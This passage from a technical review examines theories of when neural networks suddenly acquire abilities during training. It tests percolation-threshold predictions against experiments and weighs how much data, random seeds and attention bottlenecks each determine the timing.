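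Lubana and colleagues express this with a matrix D, which has a row for each entity, a column for each property and, in the simplest case, a 1 wherever the pair appears in the training data. The product DDᵀD counts the routes from an entity to a property that pass through one other property and one other entity. In the example, the entry for a stoic lawyer changes from 0 to 1, but the entry for a ringing lawyer stays at 0 however often one repeats the multiplication.

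The threshold follows from the same kind of search as in a graph with one kind of node. Let |E| be the number of entities, |K| the number of properties and M the number of different pairs seen so far, spread evenly. A search that arrives at an entity finds on average M/|E| further properties, and each of those leads to M/|K| further entities. Every two steps therefore multiply the number of newly reached entities by M²/(|E||K|). The search keeps growing if this factor exceeds 1, so a giant component appears at

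M = √(|E||K|)

Dividing the language into classes does not change the total number of pairs needed. With ten classes, each has a tenth of the entities and a tenth of the properties, so each needs a tenth as many pairs.

Lubana and colleagues also derive a formula for graphs in which some nodes have more links than others. If one starts with such a graph and keeps each link with probability p, the threshold is

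p = √( ⟨k⟩₁⟨k⟩₂ / (⟨k(k − 1)⟩₁⟨k(k − 1)⟩₂) )

Here k is a node's number of links, the angle brackets denote averages, and the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for entities and properties. The expression ⟨k(k − 1)⟩/⟨k⟩ is the average number of further links at a node reached by following a link. A few very common properties would lower the threshold, as happens when skills have unequal numbers of links. Very uneven numbers of links can also make the component grow more slowly just above the threshold.

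As training continues, the network sees more pairs. If the third phase starts when the graph connects, its onset should be proportional to √(|E||K|), so quadrupling the number of properties should double the training time needed to reach it. If the network instead had to see every property, or every pair, a fixed number of times, the onset would grow in proportion to the number of properties.

### The test of the square root

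Lubana and colleagues trained networks on languages with 14,800 to 38,800 properties, in steps of 1,600. The timing of the first two phases did not change. The third phase started later with more properties, which supports the idea that the network learns properties separately from grammar and verbs. But almost any theory would predict some delay when there is more to learn, so distinguishing between theories depends on the size of the delay.

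To measure how the onset scales with |K|, they plotted each learning curve against the number of iterations divided by a power of |K|. If the onset is proportional to |K|^a, dividing by |K|^a should line up the bends in all the curves. They repeated this with 1,800 entities and with two classes instead of ten. The table shows the exponents a that aligned the curves best.

| What the researchers measured | Standard language | 1,800 entities | Two classes |
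|---|---|---|---|
| Free generation: share of valid properties | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Free generation: probability of a valid property | 0.5 to 1, closer to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1, closer to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1, closer to 0.5 |
| Unscrambling: accuracy | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Unscrambling: probability of the right property | 1.5 | 1.5 to 2 | 1.5 |
| Unscrambling: rank of the right property | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unscrambling: loss on the correct sentence | 2 | 2 | 2 |

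The results for free generation match the theory, but the accuracy results for unscrambling do not. Over the tested range, an exponent of 0.5 corresponds to a 1.6-fold delay in onset, and an exponent of 1.5 to a 4.2-fold delay. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for the larger exponent, but they suspect it reflects the time needed to learn the unscrambling procedure, which may depend on the complexity of the language.

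There is no obvious reason why unscrambling should follow the percolation threshold. Most of the descriptive sentences in this test had a single subject and a single property. Given the words "has", "subj5" and "descriptor1496", a network that knows their parts of speech can put them in order without knowing whether they belong to the same class. But it must recognise 18,000 property words, most of them rare. That would explain why descriptive sentences are harder than relative ones and why more properties cause a delay, but if each word needs a fixed number of examples, the exponent should be 1, not 1.5 or 2.

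The exponent also depends on how one measures knowledge of properties. In unscrambling, the same predictions from the same networks give an exponent of 0.5 if one uses the right property's rank when all properties are ordered by probability, and 1.5 or more if one uses its probability. Lubana and colleagues had expected rank to be closer to cluster membership, which is what the theory describes. That expectation partly justifies treating 0.5 as the relevant result, but they have no direct measure of cluster membership.

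Judging by eye whether curves line up is imprecise, especially over a 2.6-fold range. For some measures, the researchers also rescaled the vertical axis by a power of |K|, which gave them a second number to adjust. For unscrambling, they located the bends with a fitted curve and obtained an exponent of 1.4, which disagrees with the theory. This is the only exponent that does not rely on visual alignment, because they found such a fit too difficult to define for free generation.

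The researchers also tested the formula only for changes in the number of properties. The formula treats entities and properties alike, so doubling the entities from 900 to 1,800 should delay the third phase by a factor of 1.4. The researchers ran experiments with both numbers of entities but did not report how the onset differed between them.

### Where the threshold should fall

Lubana and colleagues predict how the onset shifts, but not the iteration at which it occurs. Their published settings are enough to calculate that iteration, and the figures below come from this calculation, not from their paper. The calculation assumes uniform sampling, in which every permitted pair is equally likely to occur in a descriptive sentence.

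With 900 entities and 18,000 properties, the threshold is √16,200,000, or about 4,000 different pairs. Lubana and colleagues estimate that a quarter of the sentences are descriptive, or 32 in each batch of 128. Repeated pairs are still rare, so the network has been trained on 4,000 different pairs after about 126 iterations. The third phase began after around 10,000 iterations, some 80 times as many as that.

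At 126 iterations, one would not expect much generalization anyway. The average entity has occurred with 4.5 properties, but about 80% of the properties have not yet occurred with any entity, and no path can lead to a property without links. Missing links no longer explain the lack of generalization at 1,000 iterations. By then the giant components of the ten classes contain practically all the entities and about 81% of the properties, but the network still chooses properties almost at random. The graph in this experiment therefore percolated long before the ability appeared, whereas Zhao summarises the percolation theory as the claim that an ability appears if and only if a graph of learned regularities percolates.

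A single sentence may not be enough to teach a pair. Lubana and colleagues assume four repetitions when they estimate what memory could achieve. If only pairs that have occurred at least four times count as links, it takes about 233,000 descriptive sentences for 4,000 pairs to qualify. That puts the threshold at about 7,300 iterations, close to the observed onset.

But this correction changes the predicted exponent. A language with more properties has more permitted pairs, so each pair occurs less often and takes longer to reach four repetitions. The onset then grows roughly as |K|^0.85, which delays it by a factor of 2.3 over the tested range instead of 1.6. This simple version of the theory can therefore match either the observed onset or the exponent of 0.5, but not both.

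| Links count after | Threshold with 18,000 properties | Predicted exponent | Delay from 14,800 to 38,800 properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| one occurrence | 126 iterations | 0.5 | 1.6 times |
| four occurrences | 7,300 iterations | 0.85 | 2.3 times |

Requiring a denser graph does not help either. By 10,000 iterations the network has seen about 178,000 different pairs, or 44 times the threshold. If the third phase always began at 44 times the threshold, it would start only about 10% later with 38,800 properties than with 14,800, because the languages with fewer properties would run out of new pairs and be delayed almost as much as the larger ones.

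The figure of 7,300 is uncertain because the grammar's rules, as printed in the appendix, produce an average of 0.67 properties per sentence, not 0.25. If 0.67 is correct, all the pairs accumulate 2.7 times as fast, and the threshold with four repetitions is about 2,700 iterations. This does not rule out the version with repetitions, since the researchers place the onset at several different points in training, but it makes the close agreement less impressive.

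The rise after the threshold fits the percolation model less well. With four repetitions and a quarter of sentences descriptive, the giant components would contain nearly all the entities and 97% of the properties by 20,000 iterations. If a path were enough for the network to recognise a valid pair, its score should approach 100%, but it reached only 30% to 35%. The network may therefore need many paths between an entity and a property, or short ones, before it treats them as compatible.

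Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that percolation describes a network that can follow paths of any length. If the network could only make inferences like the one about the stoic lawyer, through one other property and one other entity, the threshold would be the point at which such inferences connect an average entity to all 1,800 properties of its class. That requires about 30,000 different pairs, which training covers in about 1,000 iterations, and the exponent becomes 2/3. Allowing longer paths lowers the exponent towards 1/2, while a network that makes no inferences and must be trained on every pair has an exponent of 1. A precise measurement of the exponent could therefore show how far a network's inferences go beyond its training data. Over the tested range, though, exponents of 1/2 and 2/3 give delays by factors of 1.6 and 1.9, which would be hard to tell apart by overlaying curves.

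The runs with two classes could help decide whether repetition matters. With two classes instead of ten, there are five times as many permitted pairs, and each occurs a fifth as often. If one occurrence of a pair is enough, this change should not move the threshold. If four are necessary, the threshold moves from 7,300 iterations to about 22,700. Lubana and colleagues report the exponents for both versions but do not compare the onsets.

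The experiment supports the claim that a network learns some regularities of a language before others, and that performance on a task improves soon after the network has learned the regularities the task needs. It moderately supports the claim that adding properties delays the third phase less than proportionally. This second claim is unusual among combination theories because it predicts how far a threshold shifts, and the researchers checked it on trained networks. The experiment does not show that percolation causes the shift. *The Concept Percolation Hypothesis* (Lubana, 2024), an earlier workshop paper, called the theory qualitative, and that is still fair.

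### The proposed test on language models

Lubana and colleagues suggest testing their approach on the Pythia models, which have 154 public checkpoints each, but nobody appears to have done so. Researchers would identify the regularity behind an ability and use it to predict when the ability appears. Lubana and colleagues recommend starting with abilities that require a model to acquire knowledge and apply it to new combinations, as the task in their experiment does.

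Other papers have used the same checkpoints to test different theories of timing, mostly for induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) treats an attention head that looks at the previous token as an early sign of induction. *The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) proposes that an ability arrives when the last missing parts of a circuit happen to align, and estimates when it arrives in six held-out models with a median error of 5%. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) uses an equation that combines batch size and context size. None of these methods tests whether a graph of concepts has become connected.

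The square-root test could not be reproduced with Pythia, because nobody trained versions of it on text with different numbers of properties. Similarly, Howe points out that induction appeared after the same amount of text, about 2.1 billion tokens, in all five sets of Pythia checkpoints examined, so there is no variation in timing for a theory to explain.

Researchers could instead compare subjects within one model, such as animals, chemical elements and musical instruments. For each checkpoint, they could record which properties the training text had mentioned so far for each animal, element or instrument. If percolation matters, the model should begin to accept valid but unmentioned pairs of animals and properties when the graph linking them connects, and likewise for the other subjects. Because the subjects differ in size and in how often people write about them, the theory would predict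 the order of these onsets and the ratios between them. The hardest part would be deciding which unmentioned pairs are valid, since real properties do not apply to every member of a class.

One result suggests that a count of pairs would not be enough. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* compares ten training runs of Pythia at each size and finds that the same ability can appear at different points in training, and on average earlier in larger models. The percolation threshold depends only on the text, so it should be nearly the same for every size and every run. The theory would also need to explain how quickly a network learns from the pairs it has seen.

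The closest experiment with a large language model studies learning within a prompt rather than during training. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025), Park, Lee and colleagues arranged unrelated words, such as "apple" and "sand", in a grid. They prompted Llama 3.1 8B with long random walks on the grid, in which each word was a neighbour of the one before. Once the prompt reached a certain length, the model rapidly became better at naming a valid neighbour, and its internal representations of the words took on the shape of the grid. The researchers compare this with emergence during training.

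Researchers disagree about whether the model infers the whole graph or copies steps it has seen. Park and colleagues found that a simple rule, under which a model succeeds once a word has occurred in the prompt, did not reproduce the shape of the curve. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed walks from a grid and a ring that used the same words, and concluded that inference and copying operate together. The model represented the two shapes separately, which is hard to explain by copying alone, but other results suggested that copying also played a part. The formal-language experiment has the same ambiguity, because memorised pairs and inferred classes can both raise the score.

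## Whether the data or chance fixes the moment of a jump

If the training text alone determines when skills become connected, two networks trained on the same text should acquire an ability at the same point in training, whatever their random starting weights. In some experiments, the amount and arrangement of the data predict a jump well. In others, runs that differ only in their random seed, the number used to generate the starting weights, acquire the same ability at very different times or not at all.

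### Inputs that the data show to be interchangeable

Suppose a network's training data gives Ann's mother and Bob's wife the same birthplace, job and age. They are probably the same person, so if the data also gives the eye colour of Ann's mother, the network can infer that of Bob's wife. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory on this kind of inference. It defines two fragments of input as functionally equivalent if they lead to the same output in at least k shared contexts and never to different outputs. In the example, the two descriptions share three contexts. An input is covered if a chain of replacements, each swapping a fragment for an equivalent one, connects it to a training example. This is a connection theory in which whole inputs are the nodes and these replacements are the links.

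Their main task has three input tokens. A hidden function turns the first two into an intermediate value, and another function turns that value and the third token into the answer. With n possible tokens, Chang and colleagues prove that a learner limited to covered inputs needs about n^c random examples to master all new combinations of familiar steps, where

c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

A rough count gives this exponent. If the training data contain a share p of the n³ possible inputs, two equivalent fragments share about np² contexts. When np² is small, the chance that they share at least k contexts is roughly proportional to (np²)^k. Each fragment has about n equivalents, because the n² fragments lead to only n intermediate values. The average fragment therefore has one link when n(np²)^k = 1, which is the usual threshold for a giant component. Solving for the data size pn³ gives n^c. Covering every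 fragment takes a few more links, but this adds only a logarithmic factor.

To test the theorem, the researchers filled both functions with random values, so that models could not use an arithmetic rule as a shortcut, and trained transformers on the resulting data. The smallest training set that gave 99% accuracy on new combinations grew as n^2.26. The exponent was the same for networks with 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and Mamba, an architecture without attention, also gave an exponent in the predicted range.

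This is good evidence that the data determined the requirement, but nobody knew k in advance, so any exponent between 2 and 2.5 would have fitted. The constant exponent shows only that a larger vocabulary raised the number of examples needed by the same proportion in large and small networks, not that both needed the same number.

The theory predicts the location of the jump less well. With 50 tokens there were about 61,000 combinations of familiar steps. If one shared context is enough, 5,000 training examples cover every test question. The measured exponent corresponds to a k of about 2, and if two shared contexts are needed, a similar count shows that about 8,000 examples would cover nearly all of them. Accuracy jumped near 20,000 examples, where two equivalent fragments share almost four contexts on average.

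Training time explains part of this gap, because the researchers measured accuracy only 100 epochs after the network had learned its training examples. In a much longer run with 10,000 examples, accuracy on new combinations kept improving for up to 50,000 epochs. It improved early for inputs with many shared contexts and late for those with few, but stayed at chance for uncovered inputs.

The arrangement of the data can matter more than the amount. In another task, the second token also affected the answer directly, so two fragments were interchangeable only if they had the same second token. This cut the average number of equivalents from about 35 to less than one. Under the usual training schedule, the network failed to master new combinations even when trained on 50,000 of the 61,000 possible examples. After 36,000 epochs it reached 96% accuracy, but its internal representations still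 differed for each second token.

Training the network to write out intermediate values reduced the amount of data it needed. For tasks with three functions in a row, the exponent fell from 2.58 to 1.76, so doubling the vocabulary multiplied the required data by 3.4 instead of 6. This training did not fully solve the task in which the second token acts twice.

### Fragments of a chain

In *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, Yin and Wang (2025) trained small transformers only on short fragments of longer chains of calculations. In one chain, B is always A plus 1 and C is B plus 2. The training sequences mixed these fragments with irrelevant letters that had random values. In the test, the network had to work through the whole chain, usually after seeing a few worked examples in the prompt.

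Accuracy on whole chains was poor when the fragments were shorter than about 0.3 of the chain, and approached 100% at 0.3. Yin and Wang attribute the rise to greater similarity between the prompt and the training data. The worked examples in the prompt were longer than anything in training, and longer fragments narrowed the difference. The rise probably doesn't mark a connection threshold, because even fragments of two neighbouring letters supply every link, so the chain was connected at every fragment length tested.

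The figure of 0.3 is also approximate, because the fragments had 2, 3, 4 or 6 letters and the chains 5, 10 or 15, so no ratio fell between 4/15 and 3/10. Each ratio required a separately trained network, so the experiment shows which data are sufficient but not when the ability appears during training.

It does show that a network can perform the steps of a task without being able to perform the whole task. With no worked example, the networks calculated almost every value correctly if given the preceding steps, but they almost never produced the letters in the right order. One worked example improved their results greatly. Success also depended on the network's architecture, not only on the data. On chains of five letters, a transformer with two layers and two attention heads per layer solved every test, while one with a single layer and a single head solved 2% after the same kind of training.

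### One missing link

*A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) uses linear networks that represent each entity as a position and each relation as a displacement. It gives them a problem like having two maps, each showing the distances between villages on one island. The maps can't reveal how far apart the islands are, but one measured crossing fixes the position of every village on one island relative to every village on the other.

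The networks first learned two separate sets of facts and could answer at most about one of 80 questions that compared entities across the sets. Rydel then added a single fact linking the sets and continued training. After this, the networks answered an average of 77.8 to 80 questions correctly, depending on their depth. Copies trained further from the same weights without the new fact averaged less than one. Adding the fact also caused 468 of 600 networks to get at least one original fact wrong, but all except one recovered.

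Nayak and Varshney's theory implies the same effect for whole fields of skill, but in Rydel's artificial world the effect occurs because a relation is the same displacement everywhere.

Even here, the linking fact did not fix the moment at which the answers appeared. The median time to 72 correct answers was 24,082 epochs in the shallowest networks and 2,250 in the deepest. Rydel predicted these times closely, but only by starting the calculation from each network's own initial weights. In the shallow case, the error on a rule is a sum of terms of the form

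z·e^(−λt/τ)

Here z is the initial error, λ measures how strongly the data constrain that part of the network, and τ depends on the learning rate and the number of training facts. For a single term, halving λ doubles the time to reach a given error, while doubling z adds only 0.69τ/λ to that time. Variation that looks like chance can therefore be predictable from the starting weights, and it may matter less than the data.

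Rydel also distinguishes two reasons a network may fail. The data may not determine the answer. More training on the same facts then gives the network no grounds for choosing correctly, so it needs new evidence. The network may also fail because it has not finished learning an answer that the data do determine, which requires no new evidence.

### A study that found gradual change

In *Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers*, Jing Liu (2025) trained transformers on sequences from the Random Hierarchy Model, an artificial grammar that builds a sequence by repeatedly expanding each symbol into several others. The transformers mostly memorised sequences during the first 5,000 updates and learned to handle new sequences of the same kind by about 15,000. They began to handle new combinations of rules between 15,000 and 35,000 updates. Liu concludes that this ability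 develops gradually rather than suddenly.

The conclusion rests mainly on a specialization score, which measures how much a layer's attention depends on a token's place in the hierarchy. Averaged over the network, this score rose steeply in the first 5,000 updates, long before the network could handle new combinations. In transformers that read from left to right, the score fell slightly while that ability developed. An average over all layers and heads could also hide sudden changes in individual rules. The study therefore shows that networks reorganise gradually internally, but it is weak evidence against thresholds in their abilities.

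### Skills that have no parts

A jump can occur even if no skills are combined. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that networks learn indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta. In their model, a network either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used quanta first.

In this model, the k-th most common skill appears in text with a frequency proportional to k^−(a+1), where a is a positive constant. If every skill takes the same number of examples to learn, the amount of data needed to learn the k-th skill is proportional to k^(a+1). With a = 0.4, the tenth skill needs about 25 times as much data as the first. The data again determine when a jump happens, but here the timing depends on the frequency of one skill rather than on links between several.

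Michaud and colleagues demonstrated this on an artificial problem with 500 tasks. In each task, a network had to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. This is a good model of an indivisible skill, because knowing only two of the three bits doesn't help predict the answer. Networks learned the tasks suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the total loss fell smoothly.

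The results on real text were less clear. Across Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. The researchers suggest that most predictions use many quanta. They had only one run per size, so they concede that the sudden drops could be random variation between runs. They also concede that skills may depend on each other, which would bring the theory closer to the combination theories. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, a 2026 paper, lists competition between tasks and missing prerequisites as other explanations of the order in which networks learn skills.

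Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, worked out the timing for a simplified network. If a skill has frequency f, and its strength starts at a small share r of its final value, it reaches half its final value at a time

t = C · ln(1/r − 1) / f

where C depends on the learning rate and on one constant fitted to a network that learns a single skill. A skill that is ten times rarer takes ten times as long. A tenfold weaker start, with r = 0.001 instead of 0.01, delays it by only 50%.

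With constants fitted to one skill, the model predicted fairly well when a small network would learn each of five skills. The network needed about 800 examples of a skill to learn it. Because some skills appeared more often than others, this required a training set of about 1,350 examples in total for the most common skill and 17,700 for the rarest. The network's transitions were more abrupt than predicted when the researchers varied the amount of data, and slower to finish when they varied training time. Results differed most between runs when they varied the size of the network, because small networks occasionally used their few neurons on a rarer skill before a common one.

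### Runs that split into two groups

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, chance has a much larger effect. The researchers trained 200 transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs formed two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. As size increased, the share of successful runs generally rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at one size. Anyone who trained only one network per size would probably have seen a jump, at a size that depended on the random seed.

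Models still needed a minimum capacity to do well. Highly successful runs first appeared at two attention heads per layer in one series and at three layers in another, sizes well below those at which most runs succeeded. The runs also still fell into two groups when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous score, the largest loss on any token of the answer.

The researchers could not afford to train many large language models, so they took a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and replaced the weights in its final attention layer and output layer with random ones. They then retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, some runs still scored near zero, while the others scored at or above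 the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, every run scored around 25% or better. The outcome therefore depended on chance only when the share of questions was in a middle range. Fewer runs scored near zero when the model was larger, and with 1.5 billion parameters, none did at 10%.

The runs differed mostly in whether the model relearned a format, and replacing the upper layers is not the same as training from the beginning. Still, the result shows how the two explanations can both be true, since more data raised the proportion of successful runs from almost none to all.

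Another experiment trained small transformers to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions. The example questions fitted two rules, the correct one based on grammatical structure and a simpler one based on word order. Other sentences in the training data favoured one rule or the other. Most runs with six-layer models applied the correct rule every time, but some always applied the wrong one. Some runs learned the wrong rule even when all the other sentences favoured the correct one.

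Rydel's distinction helps to interpret these splits. The example questions left the choice of rule open, and a method of addition that works up to 35 digits may not work at 40. A connection theory does not predict that all runs will agree on something the data do not settle, so these splits are weak evidence against it. Variation in an ability that the training text demonstrates many times would be harder for the theory to explain.

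### Attention patterns as the bottleneck

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* provides such evidence from the ten Pythia runs at each size. One task was to finish repeating a string, a pattern that is common in internet text. All ten runs learned it at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, but at different times. Some smaller models never learned it.

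The researchers compared the first checkpoint at which a model gave the right answer with the one before it. They ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt but made some of its attention heads look at the positions that the later checkpoint looked at. Everything else stayed the same, including the information the heads passed on. Changing 16 heads this way recovered most of the later checkpoint's performance. One important head attended to the previous token and another found what to copy, and the task needed both.

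This suggests that the model lacked only the right attention patterns and that the rest of the mechanism was already in place. It also counts against treating copying as indivisible, although the researchers regard their results as support for Michaud and colleagues' theory. The experiment has two weaknesses. The researchers chose the 16 heads by how much each one raised the probability of the right answer on the same prompt, which makes a large effect more likely. And the earlier checkpoint came at most 1,000 updates before the later one, so the other parts might have been in place only briefly.

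The timing may also vary less than it appears to. The researchers defined the moment of emergence by a single prompt, and found that different prompts for the same task succeeded at different times even within one run. A score over many prompts would better estimate when the general ability emerged.

Artificial tasks strengthen the case for a bottleneck. In one of them, each cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. Lengthening the row leaves this rule unchanged and gives the network more examples of it per sequence. Yet with 512 cells, the network made no progress in 10,000 updates. When the researchers added a bias that directed attention to the right three cells, learning began after about 100 updates, whatever the row's length. The delay therefore came from the difficulty of finding the relevant cells among so many others, not from a shortage of examples.

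More attention heads generally helped, perhaps because each head is another attempt to find the pattern. That would explain why larger Pythia models tend to acquire abilities earlier. The starting weights also matter. In four pairs of runs, a model learned sooner to complete a word it had seen earlier in the prompt if it was briefly trained on artificial sequences, such as strings of brackets, before ordinary text. Strings of brackets contain no links between English skills, so they must have helped by preparing the network. This early training did not consistently help with numbered lists.

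Other results show much less randomness in timing. Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of their training configurations with three seeds each, and induction appeared at nearly the same point each time. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), induction still developed when the researchers hid 95% of the training samples during the short window in which it normally forms. Useful examples were spread evenly throughout training, and those from any stage worked about equally well in the window, so no special batch of text triggered the jump. Induction is useful in almost every document, so its timing may be more regular than that of rarer abilities.

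### An earliest moment and a delay

The two groups of findings conflict only if a connection theory is meant to predict the exact moment of a jump. A weaker claim is that the data determine the earliest possible moment and that each run then needs more time to find the solution. The formal-language experiment fits the weaker claim, since its graph of word pairs connected about 80 times earlier than the ability appeared.

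Suppose the data become sufficient after 2,000 updates, and from then on a run has a 1% chance of finding the solution in every 100 updates. Half of the runs will have the ability by about update 8,900. The earliest of ten runs will have it by about update 3,050 on average, much closer to when the data became sufficient. A test for a data threshold should therefore use the earliest successes rather than the average over runs, and check whether their times approach a limit as the number of runs and the size of the networks increase.

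The constant 1% is unrealistic if a network makes hidden progress, as it does in Nam and colleagues' formula and in Rydel's. The delay would then vary less between runs, but it would still depend on the data, because common skills and well-supported combinations are faster to learn. The data therefore affect both the earliest possible moment of a jump and the delay. The architecture and optimiser also affect the delay, and the seed accounts for the remaining differences between runs.

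This compromise limits what connection theories can predict. If the delay is 80 times as long as the wait for sufficient data, knowing the threshold does little to help forecast when the jump will happen. The theories can still predict how the jump shifts when the task changes, but only if the delay grows in proportion to the threshold. The experiments with long rows of cells show that it need not, because a longer context can increase the delay without reducing the evidence.

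A network that reliably answered questions outside its coverage would refute the claim about the earliest moment, unless it had another way to reach the answer. Chang and colleagues name two such ways. A network might learn that the order of the inputs never matters, or it might reuse at one step a function it learned at another. Their random functions ruled out both, but ordinary language does not.

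### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

An ability may be delayed because the data lack a link, because the network is slow to find a pattern the data already support, or because the skill is indivisible and too rare. These explanations lead to different expectations.

| Observation | Missing link | Slow search | Rare indivisible skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with different seeds | Jump after nearly the same amount of data | Jump at scattered times or never | Jump at similar times, set by the skill's frequency |
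| A few linking examples | Bring the jump forward sharply | Make little difference | Help only as further examples of the skill |
| More passes over the same text | Do not help | Help | Do not help if there are too few distinct examples |
| Tests of the parts before the jump | Parts work separately | Parts work separately, or after a change to attention | No separate parts to find |

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) assumes that each skill needs a minimum number of distinct tokens that use it, and that repeating tokens does not add to that number. The third row follows from this assumption for indivisible skills. No single row is decisive. For example, finding the parts of a skill before the jump counts against the skill being indivisible, but does not show whether the network lacks evidence or time. Yin and Wang's networks could calculate every step but still failed because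 they lacked the right order, which one example in the prompt supplied without further training.

Rydel's comparison of identical copies is the best template for a test. Researchers could train a language model with several seeds, withhold all texts that combine two groups of skills, and save each run before it can combine them. They would then continue training each saved copy in three ways: with a few texts that link the groups, with the same number of texts that use the skills separately, and with repeated old text. If the linking texts brought the ability forward in every run and the other two did not, missing links would be the likely cause of the delay. If all three versions of a run acquired the ability at about the same time, but that time varied greatly between seeds, the cause would be slow search.

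The runs would have to be long enough for a delayed effect to appear. In another of Rydel's experiments, the deepest networks took a median of 60 epochs to reach 90% accuracy after receiving one linking fact, while the shallowest took 1,850. A researcher who stopped the shallow networks after 500 epochs could have concluded that the missing fact was irrelevant.
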